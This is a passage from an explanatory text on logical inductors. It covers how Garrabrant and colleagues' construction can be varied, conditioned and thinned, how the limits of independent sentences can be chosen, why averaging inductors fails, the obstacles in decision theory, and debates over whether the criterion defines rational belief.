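| Error tolerance | 2<sup>−n</sup> | Positive, with a finite sum over all days | 1/n<sup>2</sup> |
| Fixed point | The first price list in the search that is within the tolerance | Any price list within the tolerance | Search in a different order |

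If the tolerances add up to G dollars, the copies can together lose at most L dollars, and one copy has weight w, then that copy can gain at most (G + L)/w dollars. In LIA, G is 1 and L is 2. Other finite values change the limit but keep it finite, so the result is still a logical inductor over the same deductive process. The proof would no longer work with a tolerance of 1/n on day n, because those tolerances add up to infinity.

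So "LIA" refers to a single set of prices only once someone has made all these choices. Two programmers could both follow the paper correctly and get different prices on the first day, when only the first trader on the list is active. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that LIA's running time also depends heavily on how one lists the traders and the fractions.

One can also add traders that are not efficiently computable to the combined trader, provided their possible losses are limited too. The proof still works because all the original traders remain. The next section describes an extra trader used to choose in advance what probability an inductor would end up giving to an independent sentence.

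### Changing the prices on finitely many days

Once you have one logical inductor, you can make others without repeating the construction. The simplest way is to change its prices on a finite number of days. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, every price is set to zero on the 23rd day. This ruins the inductor's beliefs on that day, but the market is still a logical inductor over the same deductive process.

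The number of days can be as large as you like. For example, a market could price every sentence at zero for a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) days and from then on post the same prices as LIA each day. A trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" every day could be a googol dollars ahead before the prices improve, but that gain is still finite.

The proof turns any trader that exploits one of the two markets into one that exploits the other. The trader has to be modified because its later orders may depend on early prices. For example, it might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. The new trader's program therefore contains the old prices for the altered days and uses them in its formulas in place of the real ones. After the altered days, the two traders place identical orders at identical prices. Their net worths differ only by a fixed amount, which comes from their trades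 on the altered days, so either both exploit their markets or neither does.

Garrabrant and colleagues state this result for all markets, but their proof assumes that the trader's program needs to store only finitely many old prices. That is true of LIA and the googol example, but not of every market, because the definition allows a price list with infinitely many different entries. Without a restriction like this, the result fails. Suppose someone replaces LIA's prices on day 1 with a list that prices each later day's liar sentence at $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. A program can compute this list by running LIA to find out which of the sentences are true. A polynomial-time trader could then use the day 1 prices to look up whether day n's liar sentence is true, and exploit the market by betting on one liar sentence at a time, as a trader with the jumping rule would. The theorem is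 safe for changes that a trader's program can store or quickly recompute.

### Defending against stronger traders

One can get a market that withstands a larger class of traders by changing TradingFirm's list. For instance, the list could pair each program with a time limit such as 2<sup>n</sup> or 2<sup>n²</sup> steps instead of a polynomial. MarketMaker and Budgeter can stay the same, since neither depends on how long a trader takes to compute its strategy. The resulting market is an inductor over the same deductive process and still satisfies the polynomial-time criterion.

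A program has to be able to produce the list of traders, so this construction can't be extended to all computable traders. No program can list exactly the programs that eventually give an answer for every n. For any list that a program can produce, there is a larger one that a program can also produce, so there is no strongest logical inductor.

*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a short follow-up to the 2016 paper, shows how to turn any logical inductor into a market that withstands stronger traders. The new market keeps only the inductor's prices for days 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), renumbered in order. It withstands every trader that runs in exponential time.

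To prove this, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the thinned market. It computes its nth strategy in at most c·2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps for some constant c. That strategy is for day 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> of the original market, when a polynomial-time trader has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> steps available. Since 2<sup>n</sup> eventually outgrows n<sup>c</sup>, this is enough time to compute the same strategy once n is large enough (from n = 10 on if c = 3), and a larger polynomial covers the earlier days. So a polynomial-time trader can copy the exponential-time trader on those days and make no trades on the others. Between trades its holdings stay the same and the set of plausible worlds can only shrink, so its losses stay within the same limit. It therefore exploits the original market, which is impossible.

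The deductive process has to be thinned in the same way. If the original process lists on day n the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, the new one lists on its fifth day every theorem with a proof of at most 4,294,967,296 characters. Both eventually list the same theorems, so the theory is the same. The new market's prices for each day are better only because the old market ran for much longer before producing them.

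The converse is false. A market can have excellent prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and price everything at zero on all other days. The thinned market may be an exponential-time inductor even though the full market's prices don't converge. The result about finite changes doesn't apply here, because there are infinitely many bad days.

### Conditioning on a sentence or a theory

In ordinary probability theory, one learns that ψ is true by moving from the probability of φ to the probability of φ given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues define the same operation for prices:

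P<sub>n</sub>(φ | ψ) = P<sub>n</sub>(φ and ψ) / P<sub>n</sub>(ψ),

except that they set the result to 1 whenever P<sub>n</sub>(φ and ψ) is at least as large as P<sub>n</sub>(ψ). Early prices can be incoherent enough to need this. If on day 17 "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the formula alone would give a probability of 1,200 per cent.

*Logical Induction* proves that if you condition a logical inductor on ψ in this way, the new prices are a logical inductor over the old theory with ψ added as an axiom. If ψ is already a theorem, the theory stays the same, but the deductive process now contains ψ from the first day.

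The proof turns every bet against the new prices into a bet against the old ones. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ for 20 cents, at no net cost.

| World | Received on "φ and ψ" | Owed on ψ | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $1 | 40¢ | +60¢ |
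| ψ true, φ false | 0 | 40¢ | −40¢ |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This combination of trades is equivalent to buying φ for 40 cents if ψ is true, and to making no bet if ψ is false. So if some trader exploited the conditional prices, another could exploit the original inductor by making the corresponding combinations of trades.

The method divides by the price of ψ, so that price must not shrink to zero. In a logical inductor, the price of any sentence that the theory doesn't refute converges to something above zero. The price of ψ may still be zero on finitely many days, and Garrabrant and colleagues use the result about finite changes to correct those days. If the theory does refute ψ, the theorem holds trivially. Adding ψ makes the theory inconsistent, so from some day on there are no plausible worlds left, no trader's net worth can grow any further, and any prices meet the criterion.

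One can also condition on infinitely many axioms by conditioning the prices for day n on the first n of them. This works if an efficient program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the theory. The price of the conjunction of the first n axioms must not shrink to zero as n grows, and another theorem in the 2016 paper ensures that it stays above some fixed positive amount in the limit. On day n, the new deductive process contains everything the old one did, together with the new axioms added so far.

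You can therefore turn an inductor over the empty theory, which has no axioms, into an inductor over Peano arithmetic by conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic. If φ is independent of Peano arithmetic, you can then get two more inductors by conditioning on φ or on "not φ", one over the theory with φ added and one over the theory with "not φ" added.

### Starting from a universal inductor

*Universal Inductors* takes this idea further by starting from a market that involves no mathematics. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones that efficiently computable traders can't exploit. Traders bet on sentences of the form "the nth bit is a 1" and on combinations of them. Every string remains plausible forever because there are no axioms.

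A universal inductor's beliefs must form a probability distribution every day, but LIA's become coherent only in the limit. On any given day, LIA sets a price of zero for all but finitely many sentences, so infinitely many tautologies have a price of zero when they should have a price of $1. *What are Universal Inductors again* therefore notes that a universal inductor corresponds to a logical inductor, but not to LIA, and uses a construction similar to LIA's to show that universal inductors exist.

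The main change is that MarketMaker now has to choose a probability distribution instead of setting each price separately. A different fixed-point argument shows that it can. On a given day the combined order involves only finitely many bits, say m, so there are 2<sup>m</sup> cases. Any distribution over these cases determines the prices, and so how much the trader would gain or lose in each case. Adding any gain to the probability of the case where it occurs, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives a new distribution. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some distribution unchanged.

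At that distribution the trader gains nothing in any case. Its average gain, weighted by the probabilities, is zero because it trades at prices taken from those probabilities. So it gains nothing in at least one case with positive probability, and the map adds nothing to that case's probability. If the map added something to any other case, rescaling would lower the first case's probability. Since the distribution doesn't change, the map adds nothing to any case. As in LIA, the program then searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point.

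Bits can represent mathematical claims if each sentence that propositional logic treats as a single unit is assigned its own bit. A string of bits then settles which of these sentences are true. Before any conditioning, a universal inductor treats "1+1=2" like any other bit. Conditioning it on the axioms of logic and of Peano arithmetic, adding one more each day, gives a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the axioms of set theory instead gives a logical inductor over set theory, assuming those axioms are consistent.

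*Universal Inductors* presents several of its claims informally and without proof, but the conditioning step closely follows the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. Conditioning can also be combined with thinning, which means keeping only a sparse set of days. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* points out that a single universal inductor is enough to produce logical inductors over different theories by conditioning, and inductors that withstand stronger traders by thinning.

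## Where logical inductors agree and where they differ

Let P and Q be two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic. They might be versions of LIA that list the traders in different orders, or come from quite different programs. Everything that follows from the criterion holds for both, so they must agree wherever the criterion fixes a probability. Elsewhere they can differ, in some cases forever.

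### Where the criterion fixes the price

The price of every theorem goes to $1 in both P and Q, and the price of every refutable sentence goes to $0. So the gap between the two prices shrinks to zero for any sentence that Peano arithmetic can prove or refute.

P and Q must also agree about some sentences long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program writes out one theorem a day, both inductors eventually price each theorem near $1 on the day it appears. But P may start doing this on day 1,000 and Q on day 10<sup>100</sup>.

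For sentences that look random, such as claims that various hard-to-compute digits of π are 7s, agreement also depends on whether the sentences are *pseudorandom*. These claims are pseudorandom if one tenth of them are true in the long run and no efficient rule, even one that uses an inductor's own prices, can keep picking out claims with a different share of true ones. That inductor's price for the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents.

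A sequence can be pseudorandom relative to P but not relative to Q. If Q priced the true claims high and the false ones low, the rule "pick the claims that Q prices above 50 cents" would pick mostly true ones. The criterion therefore guarantees agreement between P and Q only when the sequence is pseudorandom relative to both.

For sentences independent of Peano arithmetic, the criterion constrains how an inductor's final probabilities relate to each other but doesn't fix their exact values. If inductor P ends up giving φ a probability of 0.2, it must end up giving "not φ" 0.8. Inductor Q can end up giving them 0.7 and 0.3. If Peano arithmetic proves that φ implies ψ, both inductors must end up giving ψ at least as high a probability as φ. Neither can end up giving an independent sentence a probability of 0 or 1.

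On any particular day, even these relations can fail. LIA prices every sentence outside the day's combined order at zero. The construction in *What are Universal Inductors again* gives a probability of one half to every bit beyond the furthest one the traders have traded or looked up so far. Both are acceptable ways to treat a question nobody has considered yet. You can also make P and Q disagree for as long as you like by changing Q's prices on finitely many days.

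### Choosing the probability of an independent sentence

Let φ be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove φ if it is consistent, and can't refute φ if it proves only true statements. Suppose you want an inductor whose price for φ tends to 90 cents.

Sam Eisenstat's method for doing this adds one trader to LIA's combined trader. If φ costs p dollars, the extra trader orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above that price.

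| Price of φ | Order | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false | Average, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | buy 0.4 | +20¢ | −20¢ | +16¢ |
| 80¢ | buy 0.1 | +2¢ | −8¢ | +1¢ |
| 90¢ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95¢ | sell 0.05 | −0.25¢ | +4.75¢ | +0.25¢ |

The last column gives the trader's expected gain for someone who thinks φ has probability 0.9. It always equals (0.9 − p)<sup>2</sup> dollars, so it is never negative. In total, then,

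0.9 × (gain if φ is true) + 0.1 × (gain if φ is false) ≥ 0.

The extra trader's gain is also capped below $3, whether φ is true or false, because MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's total gain below $1 and the other traders' copies can lose at most $2 between them. Since φ is independent, both cases stay plausible forever, and the cap continues to apply in both.

These two facts limit the trader's losses, although it has no budget. If φ is false, the inequality limits its loss to nine times what it would have gained if φ were true, which is less than $27. If φ is true, it can lose at most a ninth of $3, or about 33 cents.

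The other traders still can't exploit the market. The extra trader may lose up to $27, which raises the limit on what any one copy can gain, after scaling, from $3 to $30. That limit is still finite, so the market is a logical inductor.

The price of φ must tend to 90 cents. If it stayed at 80 cents from the first day, the extra trader would gain 2 cents a day in the worlds where φ is true, and after 150 days its gains would reach the $3 cap, which is impossible. The weighted average of the trader's gains also stays below $3, and it grows by (0.9 − p)<sup>2</sup> dollars a day, where p is that day's price in dollars. The price can therefore be 10 cents or more away from 90 cents on fewer than 300 days, and a cent or more away on fewer than 30,000 days. The argument doesn't establish which days these are.

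Someone else could use the same method with a target of 0.1. There would then be two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic, one assigning a high probability to the consistency of the axioms and the other a low probability.

The method requires φ to be independent. If the deductive process listed φ on some day, the worlds where φ is false would stop being plausible, and Budgeter would no longer limit the other traders' losses in them. The extra trader's gain in those worlds would then have no cap, so the inequality would no longer limit its losses in the worlds where φ is true.

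### Many sentences at once

The trader can handle several sentences by treating each combination of truth values as a separate case. Suppose φ and ψ are independent sentences and all four combinations are possible. You can choose any four positive fractions that add up to 1, such as 0.4 for both true, 0.3 for only φ, 0.2 for only ψ and 0.1 for neither. The trader then applies its rule to each case.

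If the trader's gain is capped at L dollars, its loss in a case with target a is at most

L × (1 − a)/a dollars.

The limit on the loss is one and a half times the cap when the target is 0.4, and nine times the cap when the target is 0.1. The limit grows as the target shrinks. A target of one in a billion is still allowed, but at a target of zero there is no limit. This fits with the rule that a logical inductor never ends up certain about an independent sentence.

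Eisenstat stated the general theorem for universal inductors, whose beliefs are probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. Given any distribution over such strings, any finite list of events that each depend on finitely many bits, and any margin of error, there is a universal inductor whose limit beliefs (the probabilities to which its prices converge) match the distribution on all those events to within the margin. This means that the possible limit beliefs are *dense* under *weak convergence*. As far as Eisenstat knew, his was the first construction of a logical inductor whose limiting probability for a particular independent sentence was known.

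Coherence leaves a reasoner free to learn poorly, as Carl did when he stayed certain that a coin was fair whatever he saw. The theorem shows that even inductors, which learn everything the criterion requires, can end up with almost any opinions on a finite list of questions that the axioms don't answer.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem depends on the list being finite. It fails under *strong convergence*, where two distributions count as close only if they also agree about events that depend on infinitely many bits, such as the event that the whole string is exactly W.

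To see why, choose an infinite string W for which no program can produce, for each bit, a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Such strings exist because there are uncountably many infinite strings but only countably many programs (you could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on). Now take the distribution that gives W probability 1.

Suppose some inductor's limit beliefs gave W a probability of 0.01. The probability that a string begins with the first m bits of W falls towards 0.01 as m grows, so for some m it is below 0.02. W then accounts for more than half of the probability of that opening. You could therefore find any later bit of W by checking which value is more likely given the opening.

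No program can compute the limit beliefs exactly, but a program can run the inductor and repeat this guess each day. Because the probabilities converge, each guess eventually stops changing and is right from then on, which contradicts the choice of W. The same argument works for any positive probability in place of 0.01, so every inductor ends up giving W a probability of zero. You can choose an inductor's opinions on a thousand independent sentences, but you can't make it favour one complete set of answers to all of them if those answers are complicated enough.

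The possible limit beliefs are also restricted because each logical inductor is computed by a program, so there are only countably many inductors and countably many sets of limit beliefs. For "Peano arithmetic is consistent", every rational number strictly between 0 and 1 is the limit belief of some inductor, but most irrational numbers in that range are not the limit belief of any, because there are uncountably many of them.

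The weights that two versions of Solomonoff induction give to a string differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether the same is true of any two universal inductors in the limit. Both give every finite string a positive probability, so the ratio of their probabilities is finite for any one string, but it might grow without bound as the strings get longer.

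### Why averaging two inductors can fail

The average of two coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent. Anna gave heads a probability of 0.75 and Ben gave it about 0.53, and no bookie could make a Dutch book against someone who used their average, 0.64. Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is also a logical inductor, and Garrabrant showed with a counterexample that it isn't always.

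Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. For each n, let φ<sub>n</sub> be the liar sentence that is true exactly when P's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 50 cents. This price must tend to 50 cents as n grows, because a trader could exploit a price that kept returning to 40 or 60 cents.

Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n, and let Q be built like LIA, except that its list contains all the traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the polynomial-time traders, so Q is also a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. They also include traders with enough time to compute P's price and check whether it is below 50 cents, which determines whether φ<sub>n</sub> is true. If Q's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n didn't approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones, one of these traders would exploit Q.

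Let R be the market whose prices are halfway between P's and Q's. On two late days, the prices might look like this:

| P's price | φ<sub>n</sub> | Q's price | R's price | Winning order | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9¢ | true | 99¢ | 74.45¢ | buy | 25.55¢ |
| 50.1¢ | false | 1¢ | 25.55¢ | sell | 25.55¢ |

R is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it without computing anything about P. The trader buys one share when R's price is above 70 cents and sells one when the price is below 30 cents, changing its order gradually in between so that the rule is continuous. Then it waits until the deductive process settles the sentence before it bets on another. It may lose some early bets, while P and Q are still far from their eventual pattern, but only finitely many. After that it makes about 25 cents on each bet and never has more than about 75 cents at risk.

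R fails because a trader can tell from its price of 75 cents that the sentence is certainly true, but the reasoner behind R still sells shares as if the sentence had a one in four chance of being false.

Unequal weights don't help. If Q counts for only 1% of the average, the price tends to 50.5 cents for true sentences and 49.5 cents for false ones. A trader that can tell these prices apart makes about 49.5 cents a share, almost twice as much as before.

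The average fails because of its prices before the deductive process settles φ<sub>n</sub>. After that, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> goes to the right value in P, in Q and in the average, so the counterexample doesn't show that averaging limit beliefs gives a set that no inductor could reach. Some averages are out of reach, however, because two different sets of limit beliefs have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many inductors. Whether every average with rational weights is the limit of some inductor seems to be an open question.

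### No inductor is the strongest

The sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … also show that two inductors can disagree forever about sentences that Peano arithmetic settles. The prices of any one of these sentences in P and Q eventually converge. But on day n, P's price for the new sentence φ<sub>n</sub> is near 50 cents and Q's is near $1 or zero, so however late the day, they are about 50 cents apart on some sentence.

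Q prices these sentences correctly, while P's prices are no more useful than a coin toss. Since P could be any inductor, every inductor has sentences about itself on which some other inductor does better. Q, for example, prices its own liar sentences near 50 cents, and an inductor built from Q in the way that Q was built from P prices them correctly. This construction can be repeated without end, so no inductor is the strongest.

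Each step takes more computing time, because the new inductor, Q, has to withstand traders that can compute the prices of the old one, P. Q still meets the original criterion, but its prices needn't be better than P's on every sentence. For example, Q might price "1+1=2" at zero for the first million days while P prices it correctly throughout.

### The order of the traders as a bias

A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before the evidence has decided between them. In LIA, much of this bias lies in the order of the list of traders. The first trader's copies can lose up to $1 in total, and all the other traders' copies combined can also lose up to $1. The tenth trader's copies can lose only about a fifth of a cent in total. Early traders can therefore move prices much more than late ones, as when swapping the bull and the bear moved the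 price from 60 cents to 40.

LIA still has to account for traders late in its list, because a trader that makes unlimited gains still makes them after its orders are scaled down to a billionth of their size. It just takes longer to affect the price. The sequence in which traders are listed mainly determines how long the inductor takes to learn a pattern when evidence keeps coming in, though it can have a permanent effect on prices if no evidence ever comes.

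Independent sentences are one such case. Another arises when an agent uses an inductor to make decisions, because the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses each day between five dollars and ten. Its utility is 0.5 for five dollars and 1 for ten. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility if it takes the five and if it takes the ten. It takes the five if the first estimate is higher, and otherwise the ten. Ideally, it would learn to take the ten.

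Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent takes the five forever. He builds an inductor like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. That trader uses it to push the expected utility of taking the five to about 0.5, which is accurate, and the expected utility of taking the ten to about zero, which is far too low, so the agent takes the five.

The trader doesn't lose money on its false estimate because all its contracts about the ten are conditional and are void whenever the agent takes the five. It therefore has just as much money the next day and can make the same bets again. The other traders are too poor to move the estimates much. If another trader had most of the wealth and pushed the expected utility of taking the ten to 1, the agent would take the ten every day, and that estimate would be accurate.

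This is consistent with the guarantee about theorems. The agent's utility is defined so that, each day, it is a theorem that if the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs a tenth of a cent and "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 1" costs a thousandth of a cent. The theorem then costs about 99.9 cents, as it should, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. But the probability that the utility is 1, given that the agent takes the ten, is the ratio of the second price to the first, which is only 1%. The criterion makes errors in prices shrink, but when both prices are close to zero, even small errors can greatly change the ratio the agent relies on.

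Eisenstat noted that one can repair this particular example by giving proven sentences probability 1 and keeping the prices consistent with propositional logic. He thought the example illustrated a harder problem, in which the agent can't prove what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

The agent's choice of five dollars over ten looks more like the result of a mistaken belief that it never tests than a preference. Its behaviour alone would also fit an agent that prefers five dollars to ten, with the order of the traders as part of its preferences. But if something made the agent take the ten, the dominant trader would lose its bets, and after enough such losses the agent would start taking the ten by its own rule.

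A standard remedy is to make the agent explore by taking any action whose probability, according to the inductor, falls below some small number ε. The dominant trader's contracts about the ten then sometimes come due, and the trader loses money on them. Garrabrant finds that this agent eventually takes the ten on all but about a fraction ε of days, so the choice of inductor stops mattering in the long run.

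Exploration has costs of its own, since a single bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. It can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. Garrabrant changes the utility to

(amount taken + 100 × the inductor's probability that the agent takes the five)/1000.

An agent that always took the five, and whose inductor predicted this, would get a utility of about 0.105, while one that always took the ten would get about 0.01. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same whichever action the exploring agent takes. With that probability fixed, the ten always looks slightly better, so the agent settles on it. Exploration removes the effect of the traders' order in the simple case, but here it leaves the agent with about a tenth of the utility it could have had.

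### Trusting one's own limit

Inductors may also differ in what they predict about their own final prices. Every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns, in a precise sense, to trust the prices it will post on later days. Its final prices are harder to reason about, because no program need be able to compute them. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether any inductor satisfies two conditions for every sentence φ:

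- Peano arithmetic proves that the inductor's price for φ converges to some number between 0 and 1.
- The inductor's expected value for that final price, worked out from its prices on day n, gets ever closer to its price for φ on day n.

The second condition is natural for a reasoner who trusts her own thinking. If she expected to end up 90% confident, it would be odd for her to be nearly 100% confident today.

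Peano arithmetic can prove that the prices of at least one logical inductor converge. This inductor is LIA with an added instruction to set every price to zero forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the program never carries out this instruction, and the market is still a logical inductor. Peano arithmetic can prove convergence because the prices converge by the usual proof if the axioms are consistent, and are all zero from some day on if they are not.

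A logical inductor's price for a tautology, such as "φ or not φ", goes to $1. But Peano arithmetic proves that the final price is $1 if its axioms are consistent and zero if they aren't, so the inductor's expected final price tends to the probability it ends up giving to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". That sentence is independent of the axioms, so its probability stays below 1. If the probability settles at 0.9, the inductor prices the tautology at nearly $1 while its expected final price for the tautology is about 90 cents.

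The cause is an instruction that the program never carries out. A program without it could post the same prices every day, yet Peano arithmetic might prove different things about their limits. Whether an inductor trusts its limit therefore depends on its program's code as well as its prices.

Garrabrant didn't know whether any inductor meets both conditions. He suggested starting with one that accepts a new sentence from the deductive process only if it is propositionally consistent with everything accepted so far. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the program is an inductor over some consistent theory, even without identifying which one. A reader proposed a similar construction, but later noted that one step of the proof was false and that the construction seemed broken.

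## Is this the right criterion, and does it define rational belief?

Two logical inductors can disagree about the consistency of Peano arithmetic forever, one ending up at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If both are rational, rationality doesn't fix what a limited reasoner should believe, or even which procedure she should use. The argument for this conclusion is short:

1. A limited reasoner is rational if no efficiently computable trader can exploit her.
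2. Many procedures, with different results, produce beliefs that no such trader can exploit.
3. So many procedures are rational, and rationality doesn't single one out.

Premise 2 is a theorem, and the conclusion follows from the premises, so only premise 1 is open to doubt. Under premise 1, resistance to exploitation is *sufficient* for rationality. If it were only *necessary*, the argument would fail, because only some logical inductors, perhaps just one, would then be rational.

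### Is resisting exploitation enough?

A market that prices every sentence at zero for a googol days and then copies LIA meets the criterion. On day 1,000 it still prices "1+1=2" at zero, which is hard to call rational.

One can reply that the criterion applies to the whole sequence of beliefs and not to any one day. But that makes it a standard for learning, while Good wanted a standard for what to believe today about a digit of π. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept this restriction for their own related theory. They say that no theory could tell us in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and that one can only require an agent to learn to do well in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar complaint that the theory of logical inductors contains no upper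 bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation a task needs.

So the inductors that differ only on finitely many days give the argument little support. They mostly suggest that premise 1 is too permissive.

Independent sentences are better evidence, because more thinking would not remove the disagreement, but one can object even here. An inductor over Peano arithmetic eventually gives every axiom a probability near 1. If it gives their consistency a probability of only 0.1, it also gives a high probability to the axioms leading to a contradiction. A mathematician who accepts the axioms because she thinks they are true of the whole numbers has a good reason to believe they are consistent, since true statements can't contradict each other. The criterion doesn't take this reason into account.

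One could add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to the deductive process as an axiom. But by Gödel's theorem, the longer list of axioms can't prove its own consistency either, so the same question arises about the longer list. Adding axioms this way removes particular disagreements but never all of them.

### Is it necessary?

A reasoner who knows every truth of arithmetic would price each true sentence at $1 and each false one at $0. No program could compute these prices, so they aren't a market in the formal sense, but suppose we waive that requirement.

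She still fails the test relative to Peano arithmetic. She prices "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" at $0, so a trader can take a free share of it every day. No proof rules out the worlds in which that sentence is true, so the trader's net worth in those worlds grows by $1 a day without risking any money. By definition the trader exploits her, even though she is right about everything and will never have to pay.

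Being less certain wouldn't help her, even though a logical inductor never becomes certain about an independent sentence. By April 2018 the forum author Diffractor had shown, in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, that every market whose prices stay the same from day to day fails the criterion, however cautious those prices are.

### The trader that exploits constant beliefs

Suppose the market prices claims about an infinite string of bits that nobody will ever reveal. For each length m, there are 2<sup>m</sup> sentences of the form "the string begins with 010…". Exactly one of them is true, so their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the inconsistency. The cheapest therefore costs at most 1/2<sup>m</sup> dollars.

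Diffractor's trader goes through these sentences one a day, starting with the shortest openings. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its $1 back, so it never has more than $1 at risk.

| Length of opening | Number of sentences | Shares of the cheapest for $1 | Net worth if true | Net worth if false |
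|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | at least 2 | at least +$1 | −$1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | at least 1,024 | at least +$1,023 | −$1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,576 | at least +$1,048,575 | −$1 |

The possible gains have no limit, so the trader exploits the market. (If a sentence costs nothing, $1 would buy infinitely many shares, so the trader needs a cap, such as 2<sup>n</sup> shares on day n.)

The same strategy works over Peano arithmetic, with independent sentences in place of bits. Diffractor built these sentences from consistency statements. A commenter pointed out that some combinations of those statements are impossible, because a stronger theory's consistency implies a weaker one's. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

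This trader can't exploit a real inductor because the inductor's prices change. If the sentence the trader bought yesterday has lost a tenth of its price, the trader gets back only 90 cents of each dollar it spent, and over infinitely many rounds these losses can grow without limit.

An inductor's limit beliefs, however, are a constant distribution. A reasoner who could post her final probabilities every day would fail the criterion, even though she meets it while converging to them. Diffractor concluded that the criterion seems too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit rather than what that limit is. Some readers found this troubling, and one later gave it as a reason for abandoning logical induction.

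Abram Demski, a co-author of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, found the result puzzling but far from damning. He guessed that it bothers people because they expect learning to lead towards maximal knowledge. He replied that inductors fit this picture in another way, since they eventually trust their future opinions more than their present ones. This only partly answers the worry, because the theorem about trust concerns prices on later days, and whether any inductor can fully trust its own limit is still an open question.

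### A weaker criterion and a universal one

In any one world, Diffractor's trader is $1 down on most days and only occasionally far ahead. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* therefore proposes two ways to narrow the definition of exploitation. The first counts a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second requires the trader's net worth to climb to infinity rather than jump up and fall back.

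Neither change is enough by itself. One fails for a constant market that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. One opening of each length is true in every world, so the trader has its jumps in every world, and the set of those worlds has probability 1. Against the other proposal, a commenter sketched a trader that buys longer and longer conjunctions, spending 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on. It chooses them so that the nth costs at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars a share, which means it gets at least one share each time and spends at most $1 in all. In a world where all the conjunctions are true, its net worth grows without bound.

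Making both changes at once does admit constant markets. If prices are coherent and never change, every bet is fair by those probabilities, so the trader's average net worth across all worlds is always zero. Suppose the trader can never lose more than $5. If its net worth grew without limit in worlds with a total probability of 1%, the gain there would eventually outweigh a $5 loss in every other world, and the average would rise above zero.

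Demski described a *weak* logical induction criterion in forum comments. Under it, a trader counts as exploiting the market only if it actually makes the money, and some constant distributions satisfy the criterion. He didn't define it exactly, so it may or may not be the combination above.

The weak criterion also admits markets that learn nothing. Suppose a deductive process reveals one bit a day, and the nth bit is 1 exactly when n is prime. Someone builds a market that prices every bit correctly from the first day. It fails the original criterion because on each day n a trader can take n free shares of the wrong answer about the next day's bit, and until that bit is revealed, the shares are worth n dollars in some plausible worlds. It passes the weak criterion because no trader ever makes money by betting against prices that are always right.

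The same prices are all wrong for a process in which the nth bit is 1 exactly when n is *not* prime, and a trader can make $1 a day from them forever. The programmer built the answers for the original process into the market, so its success there came from the programmer's foreknowledge rather than from induction on the observed bits.

The *universal* criterion excludes such cases. It applies to a method that takes the deductive process's output so far and returns prices, and it requires the method to produce a logical inductor for every deductive process. LIA meets this requirement. The 2016 definition covers only one process at a time, and a market can satisfy it without using the process's output if the theorems are already in its program. Demski thinks Garrabrant and colleagues were mistaken to focus on that version, because universality is what makes their kind of induction interesting.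 That seems right if the criterion is supposed to describe learning.

Demski also claimed that any method that meets the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, so the choice between the two criteria stops mattering if one requires universality. The reason may be that when a trader is far ahead in some plausible world, another deductive process could match the present one so far and later confirm that world. The method can't distinguish the two processes in time, so to guard against real gains under every process, it must also guard against merely possible gains under each.

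But Demski was recalling unpublished work, which he credited mostly to Eisenstat, and he warned that the theorem might have needed further technical assumptions. When a reader later asked for the proof, he had not written it up. In another comment he instead said that the equivalence holds for any computable market, adding that this was only roughly right. The prime-number market is computable and seems to be a counterexample to that version, so the equivalence probably requires universality.

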